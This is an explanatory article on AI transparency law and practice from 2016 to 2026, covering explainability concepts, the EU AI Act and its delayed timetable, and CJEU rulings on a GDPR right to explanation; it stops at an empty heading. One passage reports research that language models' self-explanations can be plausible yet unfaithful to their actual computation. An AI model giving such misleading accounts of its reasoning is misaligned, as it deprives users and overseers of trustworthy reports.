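# Transparency and explainability requirements for AI: traceability, explanation and communication, 2016 to 2026

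## What do transparency, traceability, explainability and communication mean?

Lawmakers and standards bodies use "transparency" in AI to mean the requirement that people can find out what an AI system did, why it did it, and whether they are dealing with AI. The EU AI Act (2024) defines the term in one sentence of its preamble, in *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*. That definition comes from *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission had appointed.

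The definition of transparency has three parts. Traceability means keeping records from which someone can later reconstruct how a system was developed and how it produced a particular output. Explainability means being able to say why the system gave that output, in terms the recipient can understand. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. The legislators added that people affected by a system should be told their rights.

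A loan application can illustrate these terms. A lender uses a model to give each application a credit score, and approves those that score 650 or more. A typical applicant scores 700. One applicant with high debt, missed payments and a short time in their job scores 600, so the lender refuses the loan.

### Why a model can be opaque to its own makers

Early AI programs were not very opaque. In the 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, and wrote its rules by hand. The program could list the rules that contributed to each diagnosis.

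Machine-learning models become opaque through training. A model starts out as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure runs through past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs fit those cases. The makers choose the data, the shape of the formula and the measure of error, but the procedure sets the parameters without producing an explanation for any of their values.

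This matters little when the formula is small. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as one reason. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. FICO's inputs included the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the average account age. An analyst can look up the weight on late payments to see whether they raise or lower the score, and how strongly.

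Even weights that are easy to read can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether its inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. He also retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept their death rate low. Testing the model's accuracy on more records of the same kind would not have exposed this problem, which is a good reason to look inside a model even when it performs well.

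A deep neural network makes that much harder. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a non-linear function to it. If the lender used such a network, debt would have no single weight. It would affect the result through many paths, and its effect would depend on the applicant's other details. The makers can print out every parameter, so the model is not secret from them, but they cannot tell from the printout what the intermediate numbers stand for. A model is opaque in this sense when even its makers cannot read off how it gets from input to output.

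Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are hard to explain partly because of their size, with billions of parameters or more. Their input is also open-ended text, so an answer cannot be attributed to a short list of factors, such as debt and time in a job. The models can write explanations of themselves on request, but an explanation comes from the same opaque process as the answer and is not guaranteed to describe that process.

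A model's transparency depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with a vast number of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that human decision-makers are opaque by the same standard, because they explain their choices without knowing how their brains made them.

### How the three parts come apart

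Suppose the lender stores the application data, the model version, all the model's parameters and every intermediate number behind the refusal. An engineer can then rerun the case and get 600 again. This high degree of traceability can settle disputes, such as whether the lender mixed up two applicants' files. But if the model is a deep network, nobody can tell from the log why the score was 600.

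Suppose the lender keeps no log but writes to the applicant that the short time in the job was the main reason. The applicant understands this, but it would be false if debt and missed payments accounted for nearly all of the shortfall. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes whether a system supplies any explanation, whether the intended recipient understands it, and whether it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. If the stated reason is false, the lender's letter meets the first two requirements but fails the third. Without records, neither the applicant nor anyone else could check whether the stated reason was accurate.

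The lender may instead add one line to the refusal: "AI was used in processing your application." This statement is true and counts as communication, but it doesn't give the applicant a reason for the refusal or an auditor anything to check.

Communicating a system's limits is more useful. Phillips and colleagues' fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. For example, a program that classifies birds should answer that it finds no bird when shown an apple. Similarly, a lender whose model was trained only on data from salaried employees should warn its loan officers about using it for freelancers.

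### Interpretability and the kinds of explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works inside. Explainability concerns the explanation a person receives. *NEWRON* (2021), drawing on an overview by Arrieta and colleagues, describes interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one, which covers whatever the model's makers do to explain to people how it works. A model can have one without the other. For example, a statistician may fully understand a lender's model while a loan applicant receives no explanation, or the lender can send out explanations of a model that nobody understands.

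Writers in the field do not keep to these definitions. In a draft on AI risk, NIST (2021) tied explainability to whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still treats interpretability as ill-defined. Anyone reading a standard or a contract has to check which meaning its drafters intended.

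Lipton tried to bring order by splitting the idea into levels:

- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can grasp by itself.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

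These terms have also changed in meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* adopts all three of Lipton's terms, but uses "algorithmic transparency" for a model whose mathematics can be examined from input to output. A deep network with public parameters would seem to qualify under that definition, though not under Lipton's.

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to be its own explanation, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree with few levels. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method, applied after an opaque model has given its output. Phillips and colleagues note that such methods often need only to feed the model chosen inputs and collect the outputs, without access to its internal workings, which is convenient for a lender that buys its model from someone else. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about it.

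Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this applicant's score of 600, while a global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, such as how it treats debt across all applicants. The weights in a logistic regression provide both. They describe the model in general, and multiplying them by one applicant's details breaks down that applicant's score. For an opaque model, a good local explanation may reveal little about how the model scores the next applicant.

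### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction that most later testing of explanations relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning.

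Jacovi and Goldberg also invented a case to show why users' satisfaction or success cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. A program highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its answer, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are designed not to show what drove the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one.

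Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to models described as inherently interpretable, a claim they say needs checking like any other. Researchers had treated attention, a mechanism by which a network weights the parts of its input, as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning. The warning seems right for attention, but it has less force for a five-line rule list, which a reader can check by following it.

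A faithful explanation accurately reports how the model reached its decision, even if the decision was wrong. Conversely, the lender may be right to refuse a loan but give a false reason. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) conclude in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* that if a model is biased against a group, a faithful explanation shows the bias.

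An explanation of a complex model probably can't be perfectly faithful, because an explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will differ from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for a given task or range of inputs, and to ask when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

The gap between faithfulness and plausibility has become more pressing with language models because they write so fluently. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings may work against faithful self-explanation, since raters can tell whether an explanation reads well but cannot see the computation behind it. There was no agreed measure of faithfulness in 2024, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes its validation as an open problem, because the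 available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. The word "faithfulness" also has a second use, which causes confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the model's own reasoning from faithfulness to the user's input. Researchers who study invented facts in a model's answers usually mean the latter.

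### Who asks for transparency, and what for

The refused applicant is what EU lawyers call an affected person, someone about whom another party makes a decision with the help of an AI system. An affected person mainly needs to be able to contest the decision. Lipton argued that an explanation helps with this only if it makes claims that could be false, and if there is some way to challenge them and have the decision changed. "You missed payments last year" meets the first condition, because the applicant could disprove it with bank statements. "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" makes no claim the applicant could disprove, and Lipton would call it "merely appeasing".

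The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system professionally. Its loan officers must oversee the model and notice when to overrule it. To do this, they need to know what the model does well and where it fails, more than they need the reason for each score. The EU AI Act's *Recital 72* accordingly calls for designs that let deployers understand and evaluate high-risk systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as credit scoring.

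An auditor or regulator wants to verify the lender's explanations. The lender writes them itself and has an interest in how they look, so an outsider needs the records behind them and a global account of the model, which would show, for example, whether it consistently gives one group of applicants lower scores. The developer, whom the Act calls the provider if it also puts the system on the market, wants to find and repair faults. Finding a fault like the asthma pattern may take technical detail that would be useless to a patient.

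One explanation will rarely serve all of these people. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation may be accurate but too hard for its audience to follow, while a short one is easy to understand but leaves much out. ISO (2025), the international standards body, organises its technical specification on explainability around the objectives of different stakeholders. According to Sovrano and colleagues, a legal explanation does not have to be tailored to every individual and may address a category such as the average customer. They see a wider gap between the professions. Engineers tend to use "explanation" to mean a technical description of an algorithm, while the law treats an explanation as a means to accountability, human control and the protection of rights.

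The lender also has reasons to limit what it discloses. Phillips and colleagues warn that many explanations together can expose a company's proprietary model, even if no single explanation does. Disclosure can also make the score less reliable. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which raises their score without making them better able to repay.

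## How did guidelines become legal duties between 2016 and 2026?

The EU had a law on automated decisions before it had any guidelines on trustworthy AI. It adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data, on 27 April 2016, and the regulation has applied since May 2018. It requires organisations that make certain decisions about people by automated means alone to give them information about the logic involved. That duty falls on the organisation that uses the data, and the GDPR does not require developers to build explainable models.

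In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). DARPA wanted to help the person who relies on an AI system, whereas the GDPR protects the person whom a decision concerns. The call's examples were an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a recommendation and a test operator deciding how to use an autonomous system on later missions.

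DARPA suggested three ways of getting explanations. Developers could alter deep networks so that they learn features people can name, or train models with a readable structure, such as short rule lists. They could also take a post-hoc approach, experimenting on a finished model from the outside to infer a simpler model that approximates it. DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, since deep learning was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easier to explain but less accurate. It planned to fund methods across that range so that later developers could choose among them.

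The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Near its end, its manager, Turek, presented results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that complicate the supposed tension between explainability and accuracy. One team used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was relying on the kind of evidence it had used in training, and corrected its predictions accordingly. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and by 1.4 percentage points each on dogs and aircraft. Explanation tools can therefore make a model more accurate, but this classifier was still a deep network, and the result does not show that a readable model could have matched it. The 2016 call had been aimed at end users, but Turek also counted regulators among the people who need explanations, to check that decisions are defensible and meet legal requirements.

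### The European expert group's guidelines

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019). That December, the group's 52 members published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which had five principles. Four of them (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) are familiar from medical ethics, and the fifth was "explicability". The Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft, and the group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The final version kept explicability but no longer listed doing good as a separate principle. It also cut the draft's ten requirements to seven, one of which was transparency, made up of traceability, explainability and communication.

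Explicability is the ethical principle behind the transparency requirement. According to Pratesi and Straccia's summary in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, processes should be transparent, developers and deployers should be open about a system's purpose and capabilities, and decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect, directly or indirectly. The expert group reasoned that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

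Traceability is one of the requirement's three parts. Developers should document how they gathered and labelled the data, which algorithms they used and what the system decided, according to the text as reproduced by PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection. These records are meant to help people find out why a decision was wrong and prevent the next mistake.

Explainability covers human decisions as well as technical processes. In the earlier example, it would include why the applicant scored 600 and why the lender relies on a score at all. When a system significantly affects people's lives, the group wanted them to be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their expertise. Under communication, a system should not present itself as human, and users should be told how accurate it is. The group also wanted people to be able to deal with a human instead where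 their fundamental rights require it.

The group accepted a weaker form of DARPA's premise, that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and vice versa. It did not rank the two. In its draft, the group had told developers to document such trade-offs, and its final assessment list included a question about whether they had tried the simplest and most interpretable model suitable for the task. The question was sensible because the size of the trade-off varies from case to case. The lender could measure it by training a short rule list and a deep network on the same past loans. But a developer who had never tried a simple model could answer no without any consequence.

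Where nobody can explain why a model gave a particular output, the group said that traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do may be required instead. The system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. A lender using a deep network could therefore keep full logs, open them to an auditor and publish the model's error rate. This would help the auditor a good deal, but a refused applicant would still have no reason for the score and, on the group's own reasoning, could not properly contest the refusal. The group also held that the need for explicability grows with the harm a wrong output could do, so these substitutes are hardest to defend where that harm is greatest.

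According to Pratesi and Straccia, the group said that developers should build the requirements into their systems, deployers should make sure that the systems they use meet them, and everyone else should be able to ask for this. The AI Act later adopted a similar division, but in 2019 nobody could enforce the group's version. The group had written in its draft that the guidelines were not legally binding, and it planned only a way for organisations to endorse them voluntarily.

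### Who owes what in the international texts

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the expert group's guidelines, ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. It addresses "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life, but does not divide the duties among them. These actors should provide "meaningful information" so that people know when they are dealing with AI, can understand an outcome that affects them, and can challenge it if it harms them. Under the 2019 wording, people were to base that challenge on plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision.

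The revised text, OECD (2024), is broader but less strict. It adds a system's capabilities, limitations and data sources to the information people should receive. It also includes "content" among the outputs to be explained, which brings in generative AI. But actors are now expected to provide the plain information about factors and logic only "where feasible and useful". The OECD presented the change as clarifying what transparency and responsible disclosure consist of. The qualifier also lets a company with an opaque model claim that providing this information isn't feasible, since the company usually makes that judgment itself.

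UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, offers individuals more. People should know when a decision is based on AI, and they should have access to the reasons if it affects their rights and freedoms. They should also be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. This procedure would serve the refused loan applicant well, but the applicant could not enforce it because the recommendation is not legally binding. The member states also acknowledged that transparency can conflict with privacy, safety and security, and left those applying the text to balance them.

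The four principles that Phillips and colleagues wrote for NIST in the same year are also voluntary and assign no duties. They add that an explanation should be correct. The OECD principles call for plain information, and the European expert guidelines call for explanations suited to the recipient, but neither makes correctness a separate requirement.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, chose to create a treaty. On 17 May 2019 its foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The organisation adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it to put "adequate" transparency requirements in place, tailored to the context and the risk. Where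 a system could significantly affect human rights, they must also ensure that people can get enough information to contest its decisions.

However, a bank customer cannot rely on the convention directly against the bank. The convention covers public authorities and the companies that act for them. For other private companies, each state may apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Although the convention is binding, it leaves most of the detail to national governments. UNESCO's text, which has the most detailed procedure for individuals, is not legally binding.

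### What the AI Act changed

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its preamble contains the expert group's definition of transparency but imposes no duties by itself. The binding duties are in the articles, which differ from the guidelines in four ways.

The most basic difference is that each legal duty falls on a named party. The provider must design a high-risk system to keep logs and write its technical documentation and instructions for use. The deployer must follow those instructions and oversee the system. A bank that develops a scoring model for its own lending is both provider and deployer. The Act covers providers who place systems on the EU market wherever they are established, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

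A deployer can also become a provider, for example by turning a general system into a credit scorer. The 2026 amendments specify what the original provider must then provide, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a readable edition of the amending law). The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably put such a clause in their terms.

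The second change was that legislators, rather than developers, decided how duties should vary with risk. The expert group had observed in its draft that recommending songs is less sensitive than recommending a critical medical treatment, but left developers to decide what followed from this. In the Act, legislators banned some practices and placed the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These are systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and credit scoring, and systems that are regulated products or safety components of them. Chatbots and systems that generate content are subject to disclosure duties, and the large general-purpose models behind many of them have separate rules. Most other systems, including song recommenders, have no specific transparency duty under the Act.

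Third, companies can be fined for breaches. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on transparency, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. The cap is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. The final text published by the Council of the EU (2026) extends the lower cap to somewhat larger firms, except for banned practices. It also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies it supervises. The Office can use these penalties to compel correct and complete "answers or explanations" during an inspection. This duty to explain is strongly enforced, but companies owe it to inspectors rather than to the people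 they turn down.

Finally, the Act relies on technical standards, because wording such as "sufficiently transparent" is too general for an engineer to build from. European standards bodies are meant to turn this wording into specifications, and a provider who follows a standard that the EU has formally referenced is presumed to comply. Standards matter all the more because providers assess most systems for listed uses themselves. Among those uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A credit-scoring company, for example, checks its own product, and without standards it has only the Act's general wording to check against.

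The Act does not forbid opaque models in high-risk uses. It requires logs, documentation of the system and information for the deployer. These duties look more like the expert group's fallback than its ideal, which was to explain each decision to everyone it affects. The legislators did, however, add a limited right to an explanation for affected persons.

### The postponed timetable

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or on a set date at the latest. Parliament and the member states replaced this mechanism with fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These are the latest dates the Commission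 had proposed, so companies gained both certainty and the longest delay on offer. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The timetable now runs as follows:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; the duty to promote staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on authorities and penalties |
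| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including most duties to disclose the use of AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026; new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses |
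| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

According to its preamble, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules because standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late. The legislators expected that starting on time would raise the cost of compliance and lead countries to interpret the duties differently.

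Member states were due to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed only five countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and three more whose decisions were not yet final. The Commission also missed deadlines. It published its code of practice for general-purpose models two months late, and in July 2026 it was still consulting on how to classify high-risk systems.

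The Future of Privacy Forum is broadly right that the Act's core obligations are untouched, but some of the wording on transparency became weaker. Providers and deployers once had to "ensure" a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any particular level. This affects the loan officers who are supposed to notice when a score is wrong. In a smaller change, providers no longer have to give a short summary of their grounds when they conclude that a system poses too little risk to count as high-risk despite its listed use. They must still enter the system in an EU database.

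Critics of the delay, including digital-rights groups, object that it leaves older systems outside the rules, possibly for good. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that a system that reaches the market before the high-risk duties start to apply falls under them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The exemption covers whole product lines, so a company that lawfully sells the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting those duties. An applicant rejected by such a system keeps any rights under the GDPR, but the bank may have none of the logs or documentation that the Act would have required.

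The exemption was already in the 2024 text, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. When the Omnibus postponed the duties, it also postponed the cut-off, by 16 months for listed uses and by two years for products. It is hard to predict how many systems will benefit, because lenders refit their models as new repayment data come in, and the preamble does not list which changes are significant enough to end the exemption.

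The legislators replied that standards and authorities were not ready. That is a good reason to start the duties later, but a weaker reason to exempt every system sold in the meantime. They could have given those systems a later deadline, as they did for older systems intended for public authorities, which providers and deployers must bring into compliance by August 2030. They set no such date for older systems used by banks and private employers.

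## Does EU law give a right to an explanation?

EU law gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation takes an important decision about them by automated means alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed this in February 2025, after scholars had argued for almost a decade over whether the GDPR contained such a right. Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people take with the help of AI. It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

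### What the GDPR says

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation.

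Articles 13 to 15 require the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process someone's personal data, to give that person information. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for information. If the controller makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, all three articles require it to say so and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

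Only Recital 71, in the preamble, says that a person should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duties by itself. The dispute was therefore about what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires. The lender from the earlier example might only need to give a general notice that its model considers debt, missed payments and time in a job, or it might have to tell the refused applicant why this application scored 600.

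### The academic dispute

Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would give people a right to ask for an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A loan applicant could then find out which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend loans to minority applicants.

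Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only an explanation of how a system works in general, not an explanation of an individual decision. They relied partly on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted the binding text to include an explanation of the decision, but the final version mentions it only in the recital, which suggests that the legislators left it out on purpose.

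Their other main argument was about timing. A controller has to provide the information under Article 13 when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, including the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, so they read it as forward-looking too. They also cited a 2014 judgment under the older data protection law, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA, a credit agency, keep its scoring formula secret.

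Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that people can make an Article 15 request after a decision as well as before it. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, since anyone who knows the inputs and exactly how the system treats them can work out why it gave a particular result. This reasoning holds for a short scoring formula but is much less helpful for a deep network.

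They mainly proposed reading "meaningful" functionally. Information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training, and it should at least enable that person to use their rights. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what to contest, and a general notice about the model doesn't provide that.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argued that a right to an explanation would probably help people little even if it existed. It would cover only fully automated decisions, and the methods then available could not always produce the explanations lawyers had in mind. Most people also lack the time, money and expertise to act on an explanation. Explaining a decision to one applicant also won't reveal that a model treats a whole group badly. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that do not depend on individual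 complaints, such as impact assessments and certification.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The CJEU first had to settle who owes the information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman, identified in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

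OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint, and she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If SCHUFA had not taken a decision, it didn't have to explain its logic, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. The court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on it.

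The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, answered yes. Article 22 has three conditions, and the Court found that scoring met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this term broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
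- It must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions to produce such scores, and it has to provide information about the logic behind them.

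The result depends on how banks use the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary forum, points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of bank practice to determine whether a score counts as a decision, the only condition really in doubt. If a bank's staff regularly approved people with low scores, the same calculation might fall outside Article 22.

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to a lender that runs its own model and has an employee make the final decision, because the Court was concerned with a gap between two companies. According to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the judgment brings some partly automated decisions under Article 22, but many others will probably stay outside it, such as an algorithm's selection of people for officials to investigate for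 fraud.

### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

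The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and, oddly, the score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that this information was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

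CK sued again, and the Vienna court hearing the case appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert said CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

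In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The Court relied partly on the wording. Where the English text says "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words closer to "useful" and the Romanian uses one closer to "relevant", and the Court treated these senses as complementary. It also relied on the purpose of the information, because people who face an automated decision have the right to give their view and contest it, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons.

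This is close to what Selbst and Powles had proposed. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which Wachter and her co-authors had read more narrowly, but didn't treat the recital as a source of duties. Some lawyers still take the narrower view. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, write that Articles 13 to 15 mainly grant rights to information "without establishing a substantive right to a detailed explanation". That statement is hard to reconcile with the judgment unless it means only that the explanation need not be detailed.

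According to the CJEU, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The expert's formula would therefore not have been an adequate explanation for CK, even if it might have been useful to an auditor.

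The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had promoted with Chris Russell soon after their paper against a right to explanation. It suits companies because it reveals little about the formula. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK.

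Under the judgment, the complexity of a calculation does not release the controller from the duty to explain. A lender that uses a deep network can't reply that nobody knows why the score was 600. It must explain the score or stop using that model for such decisions.

The other part, the phrase "actually applied", means that an explanation that is easy to understand but false would breach the GDPR. The Court therefore said that if the real assessment differed from the favourable one CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real result.

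### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

CK had good reason to doubt what the agency told her, and the Vienna court asked whether she was entitled to enough information to check it. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped her do so, but it contained their personal data, and the agency regarded the calculation as a trade secret.

The CJEU did not give her the list. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A company can no longer refuse on its own judgment, as SCHUFA did with OQ. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out national laws that decide the matter in advance, such as Austria's rule generally denying access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

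This is a reasonable compromise on secrecy, but it is slow. CK won a final judgment in October 2019 over a contract worth €10 a month, and she was still trying to enforce it in February 2025. Her case supports Edwards and Veale's point that few people can use such a right. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation is even less likely to go to court because, unlike CK, they will see nothing wrong with it.

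Companies have an incentive to prepare short explanations in advance. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, recommends that its clients do this to avoid having to disclose technical information. It also advises them to be ready to show people their credit profile and explain how different data would have changed the result. If the explanations are accurate, applicants will benefit too.

The Commission proposed changes to these GDPR rules in November 2025, separately from its amendments to the AI Act. Article 22 would become a list of conditions under which organisations may take fully automated decisions. A lender could claim that such a decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Controllers could also refuse access requests from people who misuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal would not alter the wording in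 Article 15 on which the Court based the right to an explanation. The AI Act amendments, which took effect in July 2026, did not change Article 22.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

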